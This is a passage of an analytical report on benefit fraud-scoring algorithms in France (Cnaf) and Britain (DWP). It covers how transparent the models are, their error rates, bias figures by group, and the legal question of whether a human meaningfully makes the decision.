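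To prove that the scoring is necessary, Cnaf would have to show how much better it works than simpler methods. It plans to compare the new model's results with random selection and with checks on the households that receive the most money, but its note doesn't include results from these comparisons. If checking the households with the largest payments found nearly as many errors, Cnaf would struggle to justify scoring 13.8 million households every month.

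The parties also disagree about whether the score counts as an automated decision under the test from the SCHUFA ruling. Both can cite evidence from the ethics committee's meeting. Officials check almost everyone in the top 1 per cent, which suggests that the score determines who is checked. But under the 2018 model, after a year they had still not checked 37 per cent of households with scores of 0.9 or more, which suggests that it does not. Both findings may be true if many more than 1 per cent of households score above 0.9, or if recent checks had exempted some of those households.

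La Quadrature du Net (2026) expected a hearing in spring 2026 and wanted the Conseil d'État to refer the case to the Court of Justice of the EU. No ruling appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Would publication help people cheat?

The Dutch state and Cnaf both defended secrecy by arguing that cheats would adapt. Cnaf's weights are now public, so anyone can examine the inputs and work out what cheats would have to change.

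| Input in the newer formula | Odds ratio | How someone could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 2.9 | Claim less money |
| A child over 19 at home | 2.1 | Hide the child |
| A partner without a job | 1.3 | Hide the partner |
| Self-employed income | 1.8 | Declare none |
| At least two unverified corrections that lower pre-filled income by over €150 a month | 2.9 | Make fewer or smaller corrections |

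Keeping these inputs secret protects very little. Nobody gains by giving up €700 a month to lower a score. People cannot change their children's ages, and hiding a child may mean losing the benefit for that child. The amounts paid come from the fund's own records, and 12-month averages leave little room for a last-minute change.

Inputs that depend on a person's own declarations are easier to manipulate. Hiding a partner or a business lowers a person's score, but the money gained from the lie is already a stronger motive. Publication matters most for the corrections to pre-filled income. A cheat who knows the €150 limit can understate wages by €140 a month instead of €400, which avoids the extra weight but also reduces the gain. An honest worker whose employer has reported too much pay may be afraid to correct it twice. Cnaf could have disclosed that it used this input and kept the limit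 secret, because a court could check the limit in private.

Cnaf's weights stay fixed for several years, which gives cheats time to learn them, and its 6,000 random checks a year are too few to deter many people among 13.8 million households. But only 7 per cent of the checks chosen with the old model ended in a finding of fraud. Publishing the model may help people who made an honest mistake avoid another. Parents who learn that the fund often finds undeclared earnings by children over 19 can check whether they have declared their child's summer job. Cnaf intends to use the model to plan how to prevent overpayments.

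The Dutch state kept all inputs secret despite these differences between them. Cnaf has published the weights of a working model, which suggests that it no longer considers the risk too great, but there is no evidence yet on whether cheats have adapted.

### What one household can learn from the code

Publishing a model lets outsiders examine how it treats everyone. They can confirm that nationality is not an input, find the odd effect of the maintenance question, and argue about the weight on *prime d'activité*. Some details appear only in the code. For example, the claimants found there that the input on children's activities starts at age 16, which the explanatory note does not mention.

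Suppose an inspector now visits the invented parent. From the published weights, the parent can work out that *prime d'activité* doubled the odds in the newer formula. But the calculation is right only if the fund's file has the same facts the parent used. For example, if the file mistakenly included a second change in RSA entitlement, the odds ratio for those changes would rise from 1.5 to 1.8.

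The parent cannot work out their household's place in the ranking either. Officials receive a list in order of score, as in Rotterdam, but the code does not contain other households' scores. It also does not record the choices of inspectors, who may skip a high-scoring household because of a recent check or choose a lower-scoring one because the address is on the way to another visit.

The visit may also have been unrelated to the score. The fund also checks households because records conflict, because someone has reported them, or at random. Going by the 2024 figures, the model had selected around half of the households that an inspector visited, but fewer than 5 per cent of those asked for documents such as payslips.

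The 2016 law might fill some of these gaps, because it entitles people to the parameters and weights applied to their own case. But the law covers only decisions about individuals. Cnaf could argue, as offices can under the EU rules, that choosing a file to check is not a decision and that a demand for repayment is based on the payslips. The exception for detecting offences could also apply, although it is a weak reason to withhold the parent's own values now that the weights are public.

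The parent would learn most if the letter announcing the visit briefly stated how the fund selected the household and what values it had on file for the model's 11 inputs (17 for the earlier months). Anyone with those values could then repeat the calculation using the published code. If the fund selected the household by its score, the letter should also say that the model looks for overpayments of any cause and that most checks of this kind do not find fraud.

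## British benefit reviews and the claim that a human decides

France's family benefits fund publishes the weights in the model that helps it choose households to check. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) keeps the inputs to its models secret and instead gives an assurance that a member of staff always makes the decision. This addresses the concern that software might refuse someone money on its own, but does not establish who chooses the claimants to check or who can tell them why they were chosen.

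### From a score to an official's desk

DWP's Advances model scores requests for early payments of Universal Credit. Previously, according to DWP, every applicant had to attend an appointment, where staff checked their circumstances before paying. Software now approves a request automatically unless the model or another fraud control flags it. In its public record of the model, DWP states that a human makes every payment decision, but it also compares flagged requests with those "approved automatically". The claim that a human decides seems to hold only for requests that reach an official.

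A separate programme, Targeted Case Review, checks people who already receive Universal Credit. Tomlinson, Kasoulide and colleagues (2023) explain in *Targeted Case Reviews* that a risk-based system assessed all claims older than six months and suggested which to review. In 2026 DWP disclosed that it was testing a machine-learning model for this task. According to IBTimes UK, Sarah Healey, the department's most senior official, said DWP would consider alternatives if the model did not perform as expected.

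*Algorithmic Accountability in the UK* (Currie and Spring, 2025) reports, based on freedom of information requests, that DWP has also piloted models to detect undeclared partners, self-employed earnings, housing errors and savings.

### What the reviews find

Overpayments are a serious problem for the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), DWP estimates that it overpaid £6.35 billion of Universal Credit in 2024–25, or 9.7 per cent of spending on the benefit. The largest causes were undeclared earnings (mainly from self-employment), partners and savings. DWP's *DWP blocks £1 billion in incorrect payments* adds that overpayments can push claimants into debt.

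Most reviews nevertheless find nothing wrong. The figures below come from the Department for Work and Pensions' *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025).

| Financial year | Reviews | Claims with an error | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 24,180 | 7,630 | 32% |
| 2023–24 | 202,130 | 48,180 | 24% |
| 2024–25 | 923,630 | 187,800 | 20% |
| Total | 1,149,940 | 243,600 | 21% |

About 906,000 reviews therefore found that the claim was correct, and the errors in the others include underpayments. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, asks whether reviews on this scale cause needless stress. For *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration* (2026), Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson interviewed 22 people who had gone through a review, and concluded that their accounts raise significant questions about fair process.

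DWP had expected to find errors in 24 per cent of the claims it reviewed in 2024–25, the same share it found in a random sample checked for its annual statistics. The department replies that the two exercises are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error above 10p while the reviews look for larger sums. This is a fair reply, so the figures do not show whether the targeting was better or worse than chance. DWP could find out by applying the same minimum error to targeted and randomly chosen claims, and its trial of the new model is a good opportunity to do so.

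The savings depend on when DWP counts them. Suppose a reviewer finds at the end of January 2025 that someone receives £100 a month too much, and DWP assumes that the error would have lasted another year. One method counts the whole £1,200 in the financial year ending in March 2025. The other counts £200 in that year and £1,000 in the next. Savings up to March 2025 total £1,168 million by the first method and £581 million by the second. The government had provided £447 million for the reviews over the three years to that date, so they appear to pay for themselves even on the lower figure, if DWP's assumptions about how long errors last are sound.

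The Advances model has saved far less. Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports that Healey's predecessor, Peter Schofield, told MPs in a letter that the model had directly saved under £5 million in three years. Officials had rejected about 7,000 requests that it flagged, a saving of at most about £700 each. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25 alone. Schofield credited the department's wider controls with preventing much more fraud. DWP has not disclosed what the model cost.

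DWP's claim that the model is 2.9 times as effective as random selection is also hard to check. The department compares the share of high-scoring requests that officials judged fraudulent with the share in a control sample. It describes this sample as combining high-scoring and low-scoring requests "in equal proportions". If that meant half of each, the ratio would be

h ÷ ½(h + l) = 2h ÷ (h + l)

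where h is the share of fraud among high scorers and l is the share among low scorers. This can never exceed 2. DWP may have sampled the same percentage of each group, or adjusted the results afterwards, but its description does not make clear which.

### Which groups the model flags

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, used freedom of information law to obtain a February 2024 fairness analysis of the model. It showed statistically significant differences by age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that redactions hid which age groups the model was more likely to flag wrongly and how it treated different nationalities. Officials said the redactions were meant to stop people gaming the system.

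In July 2025 DWP published the same kind of figures for the following year, so it evidently no longer saw much danger in releasing them. Each number below is the rate for one group divided by the rate for a comparison group. A flag counts as correct if an official then refused the advance.

| Group | Compared with | Chance of a flag | Chance that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
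| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People who reported an illness | People who did not | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The model failed most clearly on people aged 55 to 65. It flagged them almost three times as often as the comparison group, and those flags were much less likely to be right. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) accepted that the model was not working as well as it should for older claimants and promised to retrain it, but still saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination. In July 2026 the department sent MPs a further assessment of the model's effectiveness (DWP, 2026).

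DWP calls the result for couples good because both numbers are below 1. That test is too weak, because couples could meet it and still be wrongly flagged more often than single people, even with fewer flags overall. Suppose the model flags 100 in every 1,000 single claimants and half of those flags are right, which leaves 50 wrong ones. By DWP's ratios, it would flag 83 in every 1,000 couples and be right about only 10, which leaves 73 wrong ones.

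The same calculation gives about 27 wrong flags in 1,000 for people who reported an illness, compared with 50 for everyone else. This is evidence against the fear that the Advances model singles out disabled people, although reporting an illness is not the same as meeting the legal definition of disability, and DWP's other tools may give different results.

Flags on non-UK nationals were about as likely to be right as flags on UK nationals, but there were more than twice as many of them, so mistaken flags must have been more than twice as common too. DWP's analysis does not count nationality as a protected characteristic, but section 9 of the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality. A foreign applicant could use the figures to support a claim of indirect race discrimination, and DWP might then have to show that the model is a proportionate way to fight fraud.

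The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens who settled in Britain before Brexit took effect, examined classified information about the model. Its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) reports that nationality "or similar" is not a risk factor in the model. If so, other inputs must produce the difference, as they did in Amsterdam. The IMA was satisfied that the EU citizens it protects face no increased risk of disadvantage. Its summary does not explain how this fits with DWP's figures, though those cover all foreign nationals, not only the EU citizens the IMA protects.

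DWP could not test for bias by sex or ethnic origin because too few of the people flagged had answered its optional equality questions. It requires answers from at least 70 per cent. The rule sensibly avoids misleading statistics, but it leaves the department unable to show that the model is fair. Amnesty International told MPs that DWP may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

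### A fair review after an unequal selection

Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* reports what the campaign group learned from a three-year investigation with the Greater Manchester Coalition of Disabled People. Caseworkers do not see the risk scores and receive a random mix of high-scoring and low-scoring cases. Foxglove does not name the tool, but its account matches DWP's description of the Advances model. Foxglove concluded that the algorithm did not influence the outcome of caseworkers' reviews and closed the case, but it still suspects that other DWP algorithms treat disabled people unfairly.

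How well this safeguard against bias works depends on the proportion of files with high scores. If 95 of every 100 files had high scores, an official could reasonably treat every file as suspicious without seeing its score. DWP has not published the proportion. Officials also see the claim itself, which may reveal the applicant's age or nationality.

As with the Dutch childcare model, treating everyone alike after selection cannot undo an unequal selection. In an invented example, an office pays benefits to two groups of 10,000 people each, and 1,000 people in each group have received too much. The office selects people at random within each group, but picks 2.27 times as many from the first. Its officials never make a mistake.

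| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People reviewed | 2,270 | 1,000 |
| Overpayments found | 227 | 100 |
| Correct claims reviewed | 2,043 | 900 |
| Overpayments missed | 773 | 900 |

Everyone who has to repay money owes it, and an official can justify each demand from the evidence. But someone in group A is more than twice as likely as someone in group B to face a demand for the same error, or to go through a review that finds no overpayment. If the office published only the number of overpayments it found, group A would look less honest than group B.

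The reviews are right in 10 per cent of cases in both groups. DWP found a similar pattern for UK and non-UK nationals, who were selected at different rates although the reviews were nearly equally accurate. Its figures would also fit if fraud really were more than twice as common among requests in the name of foreign nationals. The department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so a false claim may resemble honest claims from a particular group.

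DWP could help settle the question with data it already collects. Officials examine a random sample of low-scoring requests as well as high-scoring ones. If the sample is large enough, DWP could use it to estimate how common fraud is among all requests from each group, including those the model did not flag. Publishing that estimate would show whether the extra suspicion had any basis.

An individual applicant would still get no reason for their own selection, because the official does not know it.

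### When the check itself does the harm

When an official approves a flagged advance, the typical delay is only a day. Other reviews have done people much more harm. In January 2022 the MP Kate Osamor told parliament about 29 constituents, many of them single mothers from Bulgaria, who had lost their payments while DWP's Risk Review Team examined their claims. Stevens reports in *Risky business* that suspensions after a high-risk flag lasted for months. According to Currie and Spring, this team used data matching rather than a trained model, so the cases are not evidence about the Advances model, but they do show that a human decision at the end cannot make up for months without income.

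DWP had suspended 177,638 claims and reinstated 7,221 by the time of a parliamentary answer in 2022. So few may have been reinstated because most of the suspended claims were fraudulent, since DWP had faced a large attack by organised criminals in 2020–21. Some genuine claimants may also have lost their claims because they could not produce the evidence or gave up. The totals do not show how many claims were of each kind.

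The Department for Work and Pensions' *Government unleashes £1.2 billion crackdown as part of anti-fraud drive* announces the first use of a power to make banks flag accounts that suggest undeclared savings or a long stay abroad. The department stresses that a flag "does not indicate fraud or wrongdoing". A bank flag is easier to explain than a risk score because it corresponds to a benefit rule. An official could tell the claimant that the savings in an account appeared to exceed the limit, and the claimant could answer that the money belonged to someone else.

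### Reasons that fit the form

Software can also limit the reasons an official can give. In the United States, examiners making first decisions on disability claims must use the Social Security Administration's Electronic Claims Analysis Tool, or eCAT. *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* (Talbert, 2026) describes how eCAT takes the examiner through five legal steps with a series of screens and compulsory fields. It then turns the answers into a standard document, which becomes the agency's official explanation and which judges read if the claimant appeals.

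The five steps come from regulations, but the software determines the order in which examiners consider evidence and the options they see at each stage. In one update, the agency stopped examiners from "inadvertently" using a particular rule to decide a claim. That may have prevented mistakes, and a fixed sequence can help examiners treat similar claimants alike. Talbert objects that the agency changed how the rule worked in practice without changing the regulation. If software blocks a lawful line of reasoning, the explanation will not include it, and a court will have no reason to ask why.

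In a hypothetical case, a claimant sends a payslip late because of a stay in hospital. The law accepts a good reason for lateness, but the official handling the case can only select "received on time" or "not received on time" on the form. The official selects the second, and the software generates a letter saying that the benefit has stopped because the payslip was late. A human took part in the decision and the payslip was late, but the claimant cannot tell from the letter that the form gave the official no way to record the reason for the delay.

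Talbert does not measure how often eCAT changes a result. There is stronger evidence of influence from a tool that American immigration officers use to recommend whether to detain someone. According to one study that Talbert cites, releases fell by half after the agency removed "release" from the possible recommendations. Hiding scores, as DWP does, would not prevent this kind of influence, because it comes from the form in which officials record their decisions.

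### Meaningful human involvement in British law

The Social Security Act 1998 allows computers to make British benefit decisions, although the legal magazine Counsel notes that the Act presumes humans are responsible for how those computers operate. Data protection law adds safeguards when no human plays a real part in the decision.

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 of the GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone assessing this must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling. If a solely automated decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the authority must inform the person, let them put their case, provide human intervention if they ask for it and allow them to contest the result. The Act permits such decisions more widely than Article 22 did,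 but keeps tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health records.

The Act does not specify what makes involvement meaningful, though it lets ministers make regulations on this. Guidelines that European regulators adopted in 2018, when Britain was still in the EU, required more than a token gesture from the reviewer, who needed the authority and competence to change the decision and had to consider all the relevant data.

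DWP has a good case that its refusals of advances meet this standard, because an official examines the evidence without seeing a score and is free to approve the payment. As with the EU rules, it is harder to say whether the model's selection itself counts as a decision with a significant effect. A one-day delay probably would not count, but losing all payments for months could, unless an official had genuinely considered whether to suspend them.

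The public register of algorithms gives people some general information. Government policy, not legislation, requires central departments to publish a record of tools like the Advances model. DWP published its entry in December 2025, more than three years after it began using the model. It withheld 17 fields, including the model's name and how often DWP uses it, under the crime prevention exemption in freedom of information law. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project points out that people refused information under that law can complain to a regulator, but they cannot do so about gaps in the register.

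Currie and Spring studied 51 freedom of information requests about DWP's fraud systems. The department answered seven fully and 24 partly. In four cases it released documents only after the requester had complained to the Information Commissioner. People who had asked for the same information without complaining did not receive the documents.

Claimants have stronger rights once an official changes their benefit. Counsel explains that they can get written reasons for any decision that carries a right of appeal. Before appealing to an independent tribunal, they must normally ask DWP to reconsider the decision, usually within a month. The tribunal can decide that DWP miscalculated someone's earnings or wrongly treated a lodger as a partner. A flag is not a decision on entitlement, so claimants cannot use this procedure to get reasons for it or to appeal against it separately.

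Even for advances, it is unclear whether people can appeal. DWP states in its register entry that they can appeal against its payment decisions "as standard". But the 2013 regulations on Universal Credit appeals appear to exclude most decisions on payments on account, the legal category that includes advances. If they do, someone who is refused an advance can ask DWP to look again, make a new request or seek judicial review, which is slow and expensive for someone waiting for a first payment.
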